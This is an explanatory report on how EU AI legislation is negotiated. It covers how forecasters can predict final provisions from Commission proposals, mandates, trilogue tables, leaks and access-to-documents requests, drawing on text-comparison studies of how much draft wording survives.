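# Forecasting the final content of AI rules from negotiation drafts and bargaining records

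## How EU rules on AI are made and what can be forecast about them

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Less than two years later, EU lawmakers agreed on an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which among other things postpones the high-risk requirements. Both laws went through several competing drafts, many of which were published or leaked. How well such drafts predict the final provisions depends a good deal on how the EU makes its laws.

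The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states' governments meet, must then approve an identical text, as the European Parliament explains in *All you need to know about the ordinary legislative procedure*. This procedure covers most fields of EU law, including AI, and allows up to three readings. Parliament and the Council settled 86% of the 415 acts they passed between 2019 and 2024 at first reading, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, and no act has gone to a third reading since 2013.

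### From proposal to publication

The Commission's proposal is a complete draft law, with recitals (numbered paragraphs of reasons) followed by articles. It matters to a forecaster throughout the negotiations because the negotiators mark every later change against it.

In Parliament the proposal goes to a committee or, for both AI laws, to two committees jointly. One member, the rapporteur, drafts a report with amendments, the political groups negotiate over it, and the committee votes. The committee's report can then serve as Parliament's mandate, the negotiating position an institution adopts before talks with the other begin. The plenary, or full Parliament, need not vote on it, though a tenth of the members can demand a vote. Between 2019 and 2024 opponents challenged 20 of 187 committee mandates and lost every time, so a forecaster can usually treat the committee's text as Parliament's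 opening position from the day of the committee vote. The plenary itself adopted another 93 mandates, and on those files it can still change the text.

In the Council, the presidency, which member states hold in turn for six months, circulates compromise texts to a working party of national officials, and governments send back comments. For the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, Mondaq lists three such texts between 23 January and 5 March, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects written comments on the second from 21 governments. The Council's negotiating position then takes the form of either a general approach, which ministers approve, or a mandate from the member states' ambassadors, who meet as the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper). The Council adopted a general approach for the AI Act and used a Coreper mandate for the amendment. Dionigi and Koop (2017),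 in *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty*, found that general approaches were the only Council mandates certain to be public.

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then agree a common text in trilogues, closed meetings that the EU treaties do not mention. Del Monte, in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 between 2019 and 2024 and says that staff settle technical points between the political meetings. For the amendment, technical meetings between 26 March and 17 April produced agreement on most of the proposal, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026). The political trilogue of 28 April then failed over what remained, and five topics went forward to a third meeting on 6 May. Before the April meeting, the ambassadors had revised the Council's mandate, giving the presidency new flexibility and setting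 red lines. A published mandate is therefore a starting position, and it can go out of date within weeks.

Negotiators in a trilogue work from a four-column document. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal and the mandates of Parliament and the Council, and the fourth holds the emerging compromise. Each row covers one small piece of text. Bold italics mark additions to the Commission's version and strikethrough marks deletions, so if a copy loses the formatting, old and new text, such as a date and its replacement, run together. Colours show how settled a row is. In the 2023 talks on the AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), green meant provisional agreement at technical level, yellow meant agreement subject to Parliament's final checks, and red meant that the row had to wait for a political decision elsewhere. The Council of the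 EU (2026), by contrast, left rows yellow when their wording depended on the open political issues, so a yellow row can be more likely to change in one file than in another. Many rows also list the text that the agreed wording comes from.

One row from the amendment makes the format concrete. Article 50(2) of the AI Act obliges providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The amendment gives extra time to systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, and the institutions disagreed about how much. The four-column text of 8 May 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has these deadlines:

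| Commission proposal | Parliament mandate | Council mandate | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The fourth column becomes the provisional agreement, the political deal that ends the trilogues. Ambassadors and the parliamentary committee then approve it, and the plenary votes. Members can still table amendments, but adopting one would reopen the talks with the Council. Del Monte cites an EU court ruling that lawmakers mostly adopt such deals without substantial change. The exceptions have come from the Council. Parliament's activity report lists five files from 2019 to 2024 on which governments questioned a deal already struck. They include the platform work directive and the corporate due diligence directive, whose scope Parliament had to cut further to win a majority of member states. A sixth file, on the coordination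 of social security, failed twice. If the list is complete, there was about one such case for every fifty of the 297 acts that went through trilogues in that period.

Before the final votes, lawyers and linguists edit the wording of the agreed text, but they are not supposed to change its meaning. For example, the first recital of the amendment changed from "Its provisions enter into application in a staggered manner" in the draft agreement to "The entry into application of its provisions is staggered" in the edited text from the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026). After Parliament and the Council have voted, their presidents sign the act, and it appears in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The AI Act appeared there on 12 July 2024 and entered into force 20 days later.

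The dates below come from the Council of the EU's 2023 note and its *Timeline artificial intelligence*, and those for the amendment come from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

| Step | Document | AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | Draft law | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council position | General approach or mandate | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
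| Parliament position | Committee report or plenary text | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Trilogues | Four-column document | June to December 2023 | March to May 2026 |
| Provisional agreement | Compromise text | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's vote on the deal | Adopted position | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |

Neither the AI Act nor its amendment took a typical amount of time. Acts agreed at first reading between 2019 and 2024 took 17 months on average from proposal to signature. That is close to the 18 months that the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives for the previous five years. Acts that needed an early second reading, in which Parliament and the Council resume talks after Parliament has fixed its formal position, took 39 months on average. The AI Act took almost 38 months. Its amendment reached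 Parliament's final vote in seven, with the high-risk requirements due to start on 2 August 2026 unless the law changed. The first reading has no time limit, according to the *Guide to the Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. The averages cover only finished files, so they make the process look faster than it is. About 120 proposals were still open when the parliamentary term ended in 2024.

The time left once all three opening texts exist is more useful to a forecaster. It was a year for the AI Act, counting to signature, and less than three months for the amendment, counting to Parliament's vote.

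### The rules below the law

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to later texts, including delegated and implementing acts. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Number of legislative and own-initiative reports* (2024) describes these acts as, in effect, forms of administrative law.

An implementing act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts, supervised by a committee of member states, so that a law applies uniformly across the EU. Negotiators also use implementing acts to postpone disputes. Late in the talks on the amendment, Parliament wanted to move product-safety laws out of the AI Act's main regime, and nearly all governments opposed this. The presidency offered a mechanism that would limit the AI Act wherever a product law already had similar requirements, and the Commission would decide through implementing acts where this applied.

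Delegated acts let the Commission supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can object before one takes effect. In the final deal on product safety, a new recital calls for the Commission to identify the overlapping requirements through delegated acts. The presidency made its offer at the trilogue of 28 April and the four-column text dates from 8 May, so the instrument changed within ten days. A forecast based on the offer would have been right about the mechanism but wrong about who can block its use.

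Guidelines set out how the Commission interprets a law. They do not bind courts, but companies and regulators rely on them. The Commission has issued guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices and on its definition of an AI system, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) lists an 18-month deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. The duty to write guidelines came out of the negotiations. Parliament's 2023 mandate included an article on them, which had no counterpart in the Commission's proposal or the Council's mandate. That article entered the draft agreement almost unchanged.

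A code of practice is a voluntary document, drafted under the AI Act with outside experts, that signatories can use to show compliance. The Act allowed nine months for the code on general-purpose AI models, about half the time an average first-reading law takes. The evidence for forecasting a code consists mostly of successive drafts and the comments on them, because Parliament and the Council do not negotiate its text in trilogues and so produce no mandates or four-column document to compare.

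### Four forecasting targets

For any of these texts, a forecaster can try to predict whether the rule will be adopted, when it will be adopted, what a given provision will require, or the exact wording of that provision.

Adoption is the easiest outcome to score, since the answer is yes or no and anyone can check it. Past files also provide a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable cases. Between 2019 and 2024 the Commission made 468 proposals under the ordinary procedure and withdrew 43, Parliament rejected two, and 415 acts became law. The counts cover different sets of files, since some of the 415 began before 2019 and some of the 468 were still pending, but they show that outright failure is uncommon. Timing is nearly as easy to score, because a forecast date is early or late by some number of days.

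Forecasts of a rule's content and wording are hard to score because somebody has to decide what counts as correct. This is true even of the marking deadline. Models of EU bargaining place each position on an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. If Parliament's date is 0 and the date shared by the Commission and the Council is 100, the agreed date, one month into the three-month gap, is 33, and a forecaster who guessed the midpoint would have missed by 17 points. But one could as reasonably start the scale at 2 August 2026, when the duty would have applied to these systems without the amendment. Parliament's date is then 50, the agreed date 67 and the midpoint guess 75, so the same guess misses by only 8 points.

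A forecast can also predict the right date but misstate the rule attached to it. The date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, appears in all four columns. In the Commission's proposal it was only the latest possible date, and the requirements could start sooner, six months after the Commission decided that enough support for compliance was available. Parliament and the Council both wanted a fixed deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the deal set one. The difference matters to companies planning their compliance work.

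Forecasting questions based only on the Commission's proposal can miss rules that are added later. For example, the proposal did not ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. That ban emerged during the negotiations and is now the ninth prohibited practice on the Commission's list.

Exact wording is even harder to forecast, because similarity in wording is a poor guide to similarity in legal effect. The sentence with the marking deadline has 43 words, and a forecast that copied the Commission's version would have got 41 of them right but missed the only point in dispute. A sentence in the recital on staggered application, by contrast, was restructured in legal editing but kept its meaning. In the same amendment, the Council also changed "entry into application" to "entry into force" in the text on the start date for changes to other EU laws. Under EU law,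 those two terms can refer to dates years apart.

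## Which negotiating documents become public and how far leaks can be trusted

Forecasters need the drafts while the negotiators are still bargaining. The EU institutions publish their opening positions and the result. Outsiders get most of what comes in between through formal requests, which can take longer than the talks, or through leaks from people with a stake in the outcome.

| Document | Usual route to the public | What it shows | What it leaves out |
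|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Commission draft | Leak | The direction of the reform and the options under discussion | Changes that other departments and commissioners still want |
| Presidency compromise text | Council register, request or leak | Where the Council is moving, article by article | Which governments asked for each change |
| Governments' written comments | Request or leak, sometimes publication | Each government's demands, often with draft wording | What it would accept instead, and how much it cares |
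| Position paper | Its author publishes or circulates it | The author's arguments and main requests | Fallback positions |
| Mandate | Publication | The formal opening position | Red lines and later revisions |
| Four-column document | Request or leak | Compromise wording, row by row | Trades between rows, and the reasons for them |
| Consolidated text after the deal | Publication, sometimes a leak first | Nearly the final law | Legal editing and governments' second thoughts |

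Drafts of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act's 2026 amendment leaked before the Commission proposed them, and the full text of the AI Act deal leaked before its official release.

Council mandates have become easier to obtain since Dionigi and Koop's study. The Council has told EU judges that it publishes general approaches and the initial mandates that ambassadors approve (General Court, *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union*, 2025). This practice does not cover revised mandates, so a forecaster may not see a revision in time, such as the one ambassadors made in April 2026 during the talks on the AI amendment.

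Governments' written comments circulate in the Council as working papers coded WK. According to El Harch's *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, they are often the only written evidence of member states' positions. In court, the Council described them as early remarks by technical experts, made without political commitment, that governments sometimes changed later. Emilio De Capitani, who brought the case, disputed the lack of commitment. The Council had a reason to make the papers look unimportant, but a forecaster should still give an early comment less weight than a later one. Six governments sent no written comments on the second compromise text of the AI amendment, and their silence is not evidence of a middle position.

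### The law on access

EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Before it has decided a matter, an institution may refuse to release a document if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours release. The applicant can then ask the institution to reconsider. If it refuses again or does not reply in time, the applicant can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

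De Capitani, a former secretary of Parliament's civil liberties committee, asked Parliament in 2015 for the tables from ongoing trilogues in justice, home affairs and data protection. Parliament found seven and released five in full. For the other two, on the EU police agency Europol, it withheld the fourth column. It argued that disclosure would put its negotiators under public pressure, damage trust with the Council and misrepresent positions that were not yet final. The General Court annulled the refusal in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018).

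The Council and the Commission had asked the judges for a general presumption of secrecy, so that the institutions could withhold the fourth column of any ongoing trilogue without examining it. The judges declined because EU courts had accepted such presumptions only for administrative and judicial files, and trilogue tables are part of law-making, where access should be wider. Parliament therefore had to show that releasing these two tables would cause specific and foreseeable harm. The judges read them and found general rules about an agency, notes on points for later discussion and several empty cells, none of it especially sensitive. Parliament had no evidence that public reaction would go beyond what any legislator can expect. The judges also rejected the argument that the secrecy was temporary, because trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average, by De Capitani's uncontested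 figure, and usually settled the final text.

The judgment gives a right to the fourth column on request, but it lets institutions refuse in "duly justified cases" and does not require them to publish the tables unprompted. The judges rejected Parliament's argument about inaccuracy because they thought the public could understand that a draft may change, but the warning is still useful to anyone forecasting from the table.

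In January 2023 the General Court ruled against the Council over working-party papers on company accounts, as the CJEU's *The Council must grant access to documents drawn up within its working* (2023) explains. Two months later De Capitani asked for 33 WK papers. The Council released 27 in full and three in part, and refused three. De Capitani challenged two of the refusals in court, both for papers containing governments' comments on asylum files. The Council had argued that the comments would reveal "the trade-offs and compromises requested or accepted by delegations", which is what a forecaster would want to know. The General Court annulled the refusal on 29 October 2025, more than 17 months after the two asylum laws had passed. It also held that a request for access does not oblige an institution to put a document in its public register, so a paper released to one applicant may reach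 nobody else.

Even a cooperative institution can take up to 30 working days to send its first reply to a request, according to *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns for publication. That is six weeks, as long as the AI amendment took from Parliament's mandate to the deal, so an applicant who wrote on the first day could have received an on-time answer after the deal. On 30 January 2024, ClientEarth requested the dates and agendas of the trilogues on packaging waste, and it received an answer on 13 March, nine days after the agreement. The AI Act's trilogues lasted about six months, which left time for several requests.

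The Ombudsman has pressed for publication without requests. ClientEarth counts only two of the proposals from the Ombudsman's inquiries between 2015 and 2018 as carried out, since the institutions now publish their initial positions and the final outcome. It does not count the publication of four-column documents among them. The Ombudsman took up these documents again in 2023, in a case about the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. FragDenStaat's *EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses* (2023) describes the case as one of delay, while ClientEarth writes that Parliament replied on time but sent an older version of the table. On either account, the applicant lacked the current text. Delay is also a wider problem. Complaints about access rose from about 30% of the Ombudsman's cases in earlier years to more than 40% in 2024, according to The Brussels Times'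 *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*.

Parliament now releases tables in batches. Correspondence on AsktheEU (2026), a website for such requests, shows that De Capitani's request for papers from the trilogues between 24 April and 9 June 2026 was the 27th since March 2023, or about one every six weeks. Parliament identified the tables and warned that cells in the fourth column do not count as agreed text. The request's dates covered the last two trilogues on the AI amendment, but a batch running to 9 June came too late to help forecast the deal struck on 7 May. Such requests are more useful for building a record of past files, which a forecaster can use to measure how often fourth-column wording changed.

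### Why people leak, and what that does to the sample

Leaks fill some of the gap in time, but the people who leak choose what to release and when. In *Bureaucratic politics and the prevention of leaks in the European Commission*, Patz describes leaks as frequent at the Commission and writes that administrations usually do little to prevent them beyond complaining in public. Research on the Council covers leaks less than it covers what Council officials will tell researchers in confidence.

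An official who is losing an argument inside an institution may leak a draft to rouse opposition outside it. Such leaks contain an unusually high share of provisions that someone thinks can still be stopped, so a forecaster who used them to estimate how often draft provisions survive would get too low a figure. The leak may also cause provisions to change, so even a genuine draft can be a poor guide to the final law.

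A negotiator who has just won a concession has the opposite motive for leaking, because publicity makes it harder for the other side to retreat. The leaked wording may well hold, but the leaker has little reason to include what was given in exchange, which can sit in a different row of the negotiating document. Negotiators treat nothing as agreed until everything is, so the concession can be lost if the other half of the trade falls through.

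The Commission may also leak drafts itself to test reactions. An EU source quoted in The Brussels Times' *A leaky Commission* thought it clearly had a plan for making certain information public. The columnist, who had talked to several leakers, found this the most plausible explanation for the leaks under the new Commission. These sources are anonymous and have an interest in how the leaks look. If this explanation is right, some leaked drafts contain options that nobody has settled on, and the reaction in the following weeks may be better evidence about the proposal than the draft is.

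Outsiders can rarely establish a leaker's motive, but the extent of the leak gives some indication of it. A leaker who releases a single article or a photographed page has selected it. A complete table also includes the hundreds of undisputed rows, so it gives a fairer sample of provisions, although the leaker still chose when to release it. Much information never reaches the press. According to ClientEarth, lobby groups with money and connections get information about trilogues informally, so the absence of a leak is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

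### Checking a leaked text

A forecaster can first check whether the three public columns of a leaked four-column document, the Commission's proposal and the two mandates, match the published versions word for word. This check exposes a crude forgery, but not a genuine table in which someone has altered the fourth column. Detecting that change requires a second copy from another source, or later confirmation from a negotiator or an official release.

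Council papers have a standard header with a number, date, subject codes, sender and addressees. The Council of the EU's *Closure of the Inquiry regarding complaint 2976/2025/AGU* (2026), for example, is numbered 6734/26 and dated 26 February 2026. Anyone can copy a header, so the number needs checking against a public list, such as the Austrian parliament's database, which includes many Council papers. Papers can be listed even when their text is secret. In *List WK documents (Feb16th until March 06th 2023)*, De Capitani (2023) could request papers by number and title, including a four-column table on the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac. Numbers also rise through the year. The Austrian database lists 16799/25 under 11 December 2025. A paper numbered close to 6734/26 but dated June would need an explanation. It might be a revision, which keeps the original number and adds a suffix such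 as REV 1.

The date on a document can mean several things. The Austrian entry for the Council of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-255/24, Nouwen v Council* (2025) shows that the document was created on 14 December 2025, reached Vienna on 15 December and was meant for a meeting on 9 January 2026. A newspaper that obtained such a paper in January might call it new when it was almost four weeks old. In a six-week negotiation, a forecaster has to date a text by when officials wrote it.

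Checking a table's version matters as much as checking its authenticity. In the Digital Markets Act case, according to ClientEarth, Parliament itself gave an applicant an outdated table. Meeting agendas can help identify the version because they refer to row numbers. One agenda for the packaging talks listed rows 243a to 249a under a single article, so a table without those rows would come from another stage or another file. Parliament also told De Capitani to read each table together with the agenda of its meeting.

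The status of each cell also needs checking. The fourth column held provisional compromise text in one of the two Europol tables, but in the other it held the Council presidency's first reactions to Parliament's amendments, such as "the Parliament is invited to reconsider its amendment". A forecaster who mistook these reactions for agreed text would have recorded one side's reply as the outcome. Empty cells carry little information, because negotiators discuss wording before they enter it.

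Some leaks can be checked only after a law passes. In September 2024, four months after the asylum laws passed, the Council opened the two disputed papers to anyone who asked. Forecasters can compare such releases with earlier leaks to see which journalists and outlets passed on accurate, current texts. This can help them decide how much weight to give their next one.

### How much of a position can be read from paper

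Even a genuine, current document gives only part of what a bargaining model needs. These models need each government's position on the issue scale and its salience, meaning how much it cares about that issue compared with others. The main test of whether documents can supply this information comes from the research behind *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book that compared such models. The researchers asked specialists in each policy area, many of them close to the talks, to estimate the positions. *Comparison of expert judgements with each other and with information from Council documentation* (Thomson, 2009) checked those estimates against one another and against Council papers on some of the proposals.

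Thomson concluded that the documents supplement the experts but cannot replace them. Working-party discussions are so technical that a reader often cannot tell a side issue from the political dispute. Points that look separate on paper can also belong to one issue, and a forecaster who scored them separately would count the same dispute several times. The documents offered no acceptable measure of salience, so the compromise model, which averages all positions weighted by power and salience, cannot run on documents alone. Many experts mentioned an unwritten rule against revealing other governments' positions. Unlike leakers, they answered questions that somebody else had chosen, and many still revealed those positions for research, on condition that the book thanked their institutions and not them by name.

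The project grew into the largest dataset on EU decision-making, with 141 proposals from 1999 to 2019 and 494 interviews, according to Bicchi and Arregui (2025) in *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU*. They write that votes understate disagreement, because governments avoid opposing each other in public, and that researchers have used official documents mostly to study procedure, such as how fast a law passes. They add that interviews take time and are affected by individual bias. Researchers compare interviews with documents and other interviews to reduce that bias, but cannot quantify their confidence in the result.

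Another dataset that Bicchi and Arregui review combines documents and interviews in a way a forecaster could copy. For 47 disputed issues in the economic reforms after the eurozone crisis, its researchers went through about 5,000 documents and media reports before interviewing anyone, which reduced the number of meetings. Bicchi and Arregui caution that this may work only where the press follows the talks closely. The press did follow the AI Act and its amendment closely. On such files, a forecaster can take most positions from mandates, comments and news reports, and use the few available conversations to learn what documents show poorly, namely which points belong together and which ones a government would give up.

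## How much of the opening texts survives negotiation, and whose text prevails

When trilogues begin, a forecaster can usually read the Commission's proposal and the mandates of Parliament and the Council in full. Political scientists have compared such texts with the final laws on several hundred past files, mostly using programs that count changed words. Their results give base rates for how much of a draft survives, but conflict on which mandate better predicts the final law where the two differ.

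### How a program compares two texts

Before comparing the texts, researchers remove punctuation, convert capital letters to lowercase, delete stopwords (common words such as "the" and "from") and reduce the remaining words to their stems, so that "conformed" and "conformation" both become "conform". This lowers the risk that spelling errors and other noise count as amendments.

A program then finds the minimum edit distance, the smallest number of operations that turns one text into the other. DocuToads, which the political scientists Cross and Hermansson built for legislative texts, can delete, insert, substitute or move words. Suppose an invented rule changes from "Providers shall store logs for six months" to "Deployers shall store logs for twelve months". After cleaning, each version has six words, and two substitutions turn one into the other. Dividing two by six gives a distance of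 0.33.

Those two edits shift the duty from the companies that make a system to the organisations that use it, and they double its length. Changes that leave the meaning intact can take more edits. Lawyers reworded the recital on staggered application in the AI amendment without changing its meaning, and the change takes three edits, although the first version has only five words after cleaning. The word "not" is a special problem because many standard stopword lists include it. Deleting it during cleaning makes "shall store" and "shall not store" identical, while keeping it leaves them one edit apart.

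### Where the words of a finished law come from

*The origins of EU legislation* (Laloux and Delreux, 2021) traces each word of 219 acts adopted between 2012 and 2018 to the stage of law-making where it first appeared. An earlier conference draft, Laloux and Delreux's *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, describes the method. A program counts the words in the final act that were already in the Commission's proposal and removes them. It then does the same for words found in Parliament's position, the Council's position or both. Any words still left were added during the trilogues. Dividing each count by the length of the act gives the share of the text that came from each source.

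*The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (Egendal, 2025) reports that, on average, 63% of a law's words came from the Commission's proposal, 33% from the positions of Parliament and the Council, and 4% from the trilogues. The three opening texts therefore contain about 96% of the words in an average law. Trilogue negotiators mostly choose among existing wordings, so a forecast that picks one of these will usually come closer to the final text than one that invents a compromise. Dates and amounts are an exception, because negotiators can easily settle on a number that nobody proposed.

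The 63% is a share of the finished law, and the share of the proposal that survives can be quite different. If a 10,000-word proposal becomes a 14,000-word law, 63% of the law is 8,820 words, or 88% of the proposal. If the law stays at 10,000 words, only 63% of the proposal survives. Parliament and the Council can therefore add a lot to a proposal while removing little of it.

Four per cent can be enough text for a new prohibition and its exceptions. The think tank Bruegel puts the average length of the articles and annexes in proposals under Commission president Ursula von der Leyen at 8,582 words, up from 4,501 under Romano Prodi two decades earlier. Four per cent of the longer figure is about 340 words.

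The method may also undercount what trilogues contribute. As the conference draft describes it, the method attributes a word to the Commission if the word appears in the proposal, with no stated requirement that it be in the same place. In the AI amendment, for example, negotiators set the marking deadline at 2 December 2026, a date that none of the three opening texts had for that duty. But "December" was already in the Commission's proposal, in the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and "2026" was in Parliament's version of the deadline. A program that looked for words anywhere in the documents could trace every part of the new date to an older text.

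Most of the 33% from Parliament and the Council is wording that both mandates share, which is by far the largest source of text after the proposal itself. In the conference draft, which covered 278 acts and had nearly the same overall shares, about 24% of the words in a law were in both institutions' positions but not in the proposal, while 6% were in Parliament's position alone and 3% in the Council's alone. These percentages are shares of the finished law, so they do not give the chance that shared wording survives negotiation. Still, negotiators have little reason to reopen a passage both sides already agree on, so a forecaster can reasonably treat it as close to settled.

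Laloux and Delreux offer two explanations for the Council's small share. The Council usually adopts its position after Parliament and probably copies in some of Parliament's amendments, which then count as shared. The Council also tends to prefer the existing law, so it is more likely to delete parts of a proposal than to write new ones. Deletions add no text to count, so a government that gets a whole article removed may have won the most important dispute in the file without adding to the Council's share.

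The more the institutions' opening positions differed, the smaller the share of the final act that came from the Commission. Laloux and Delreux measured this conflict by comparing the three opening texts with one another in DocuToads. Because the measure doesn't use the final act, a forecaster can calculate it on the day the last mandate appears and give the Commission's text less weight the more the three texts differ.

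In the conference draft's preliminary breakdowns, the Commission's share was lower for directives, which governments have to write into national law, than for regulations and decisions. It also varied with the parliamentary committee in charge, and was highest for regional development. Both AI laws are regulations, which by itself would favour the Commission's wording, but a forecaster would still have to check how far the mandates had moved from it.

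The results also depend on which files are compared. Laloux (2024), in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, measured how much proposals changed in 1,192 files from 1999 to 2016. The measure is an edit distance from 0 to 1, roughly the chance that a given word of the proposal changes. In 19% of the files, which Laloux calls trivial agreements, Parliament and the Council agreed without needing to negotiate. The edit distance for these was 0.28 lower than for laws passed at a formal second reading, a very large gap on this scale.

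Earlier researchers often grouped trivial agreements with laws that went through the formal procedure, which made trilogues look as if they led to heavier rewriting. When Laloux grouped the files that way, trilogue deals also changed proposals more than second-reading laws did, by 0.12. Once the trivial agreements had their own category, trilogue deals changed proposals slightly less, by 0.04. A forecaster who wants a base rate for a contested AI law should likewise leave out undisputed files, because they make proposals look more durable than they are. Laloux's model explained only about 30% of the variation between files, even with control variables such as the type and complexity of a law, so a category's average is a weak guide to any single law.

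### How far negotiators move from their mandates

In trilogues, the rapporteur negotiates for Parliament and the presidency for the Council. To measure how far each departs from the mandate, Laloux and Delreux (2018), in *How much do agents in trilogues deviate from their principals' instructions?*, constructed a deviation index:

D = (|Ma − T| − |Ma − Mb| / 2) / Wa

D is the deviation score of one institution's negotiator on one file. Ma is that institution's mandate, Mb is the other institution's mandate, T is the text agreed in trilogue, and Wa is the number of words in Ma. The vertical bars stand for edit distance, so |Ma − T| is the number of edits needed to turn the mandate into the agreed text. The formula subtracts half the distance between the two mandates, because each side would move that far if they met in the middle. Dividing by Wa makes scores comparable between long and short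 laws.

Suppose Parliament's mandate has 10,000 words and is 4,000 edits from the outcome and 3,000 edits from the Council's mandate. Meeting in the middle would take 1,500 edits. Parliament's negotiator moved 2,500 edits further than that, which divided by 10,000 words gives a score of 0.25. If the Council's mandate is equally long and 2,000 edits from the outcome, its score is 500 divided by 10,000, or 0.05. A score of zero means the negotiator moved exactly half the distance between the mandates, and a negative score means less than half.

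In the study, Parliament's mandate is normally the committee's report, and the Council's is the position the ambassadors adopted before the first trilogue. Laloux and Delreux counted the whole text of each mandate, including sentences carried over from the Commission's proposal, because leaving a sentence alone also expresses a preference. They applied the index to 111 first-reading deals from December 2012 to 2016, which gave 222 scores, one for each side of each deal. The average was 0.303, and only 10 scores were zero or lower. Parliament's negotiators averaged 0.40 and Council presidencies 0.21.

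Laloux and Delreux conclude that negotiators go further than a deal requires. The positive average score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the formula makes a positive average likely. If the program finds the true minimum number of edits, going from one mandate to the other through the outcome takes at least as many edits as going directly. When the mandates are equally long, the two scores therefore cannot add up to less than zero. Their sum is zero only if negotiators in effect settle each difference by taking one side's words and add nothing of their own. The sum rises if they add a new phrase or return to the Commission's wording where both mandates had changed it. Any legal editing before Parliament votes also raises it.

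The gap between the two institutions' scores is more informative, because half the distance between the mandates is the same for both and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For mandates of similar length, the gap of 0.19 means that the outcome was about 19 edits per 100 words further from Parliament's mandate than from the Council's, so the Council's text did better on this measure.

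These scores can be consistent with the finding that trilogues supply only 4% of a law's words, because edit distance also counts every word that negotiators drop from a mandate. If negotiators delete half of Parliament's additions in trilogue, Parliament's negotiator gets a high deviation score even if no new words are added to the law.

Laloux and Delreux checked the index against three case studies by researchers who had followed particular negotiations, one of which covered two rail laws.

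| File | Parliament's rapporteur | Council presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Animal testing directive | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Regulation on public rail services | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| Directive on rail governance | 0.55 | −0.31 |
| Decision on a reserve for the EU carbon market | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The scores fit the case studies, which had found that Parliament gave up more on animal testing and rail, while both sides made several concessions on the carbon market. This is a small test, though, and Laloux and Delreux wrote the carbon market study themselves. It also shows only that the index can identify which side gave more ground within a file, not that a score of 0.6 on one law reflects a bigger concession than 0.4 on another.

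One proposed reason for the gap may not apply to AI. Laloux and Delreux suggest that the Council benefits from usually adopting its mandate after Parliament has published its own, because it can then give its presidency more precise instructions. On both AI laws, however, the Council settled its position first, six months before Parliament on the AI Act and 13 days before it on the amendment. If the order explains much of the Council's advantage, a forecaster should expect a smaller advantage on these files. The other suggested reason still applies. A minority of governments can block a deal in the Council, whereas opponents in Parliament need a majority, so the presidency has less room to depart from its mandate.

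### Whether a united institution gets more

Laloux and Delreux found no sign that negotiators with broad support at home have more freedom to compromise. They measured support in Parliament by the share of votes for the mandate, and support in the Council by how few comments governments had made against it. The correlation between support and deviation from the mandate was −0.13 for Parliament and −0.03 for the Council, and neither differed significantly from zero. The size of the rapporteur's political group and of the country holding the presidency made no difference either.

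*Bargaining power in informal trilogues* (Haag 2022) tests the idea that negotiators get more when they can credibly claim that their hands are tied. They can do so if their members all want much the same thing and will not accept an alternative, or if their members are so divided that any change would break a fragile compromise. Haag measured bargaining success by the edit distance between the mandate and the trilogue outcome. The results supported the idea for Parliament but not for the Council. According to Egendal's summary, Parliament did better when its members' preferences were either very similar or very different.

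The two results are compatible. If Parliament does well when it is very united or very divided and worse in between, its success plotted against its unity forms a U. A simple correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be near zero for such a pattern. The two studies also measured different things, since a large majority can pass a mandate even when its members would each have preferred something else. The vote on Parliament's mandate is therefore poor evidence of how firmly its negotiators will hold. Forecasters can learn more from whether the groups that voted for the mandate would also accept the Council's version.

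### The disagreement over conciliation

Much of the older evidence on which institution wins comes from conciliation, the stage that follows if two readings fail to produce agreement. A committee with equal numbers from Parliament and the Council negotiates a joint text, which both institutions then accept or reject without amendment. Because the committee received only files that the institutions had failed to agree on earlier, this evidence comes from hard cases.

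Franchino and Mariotto (2012), in *Explaining negotiations in the conciliation committee*, examined 179 of the 184 files that reached conciliation between 1993 and February 2012. They used Wordfish, a program that places documents on a line according to how often each word appears in them. It assumes that the expected count of word j in document i equals

exp(αi + ψj + βj × ωi)

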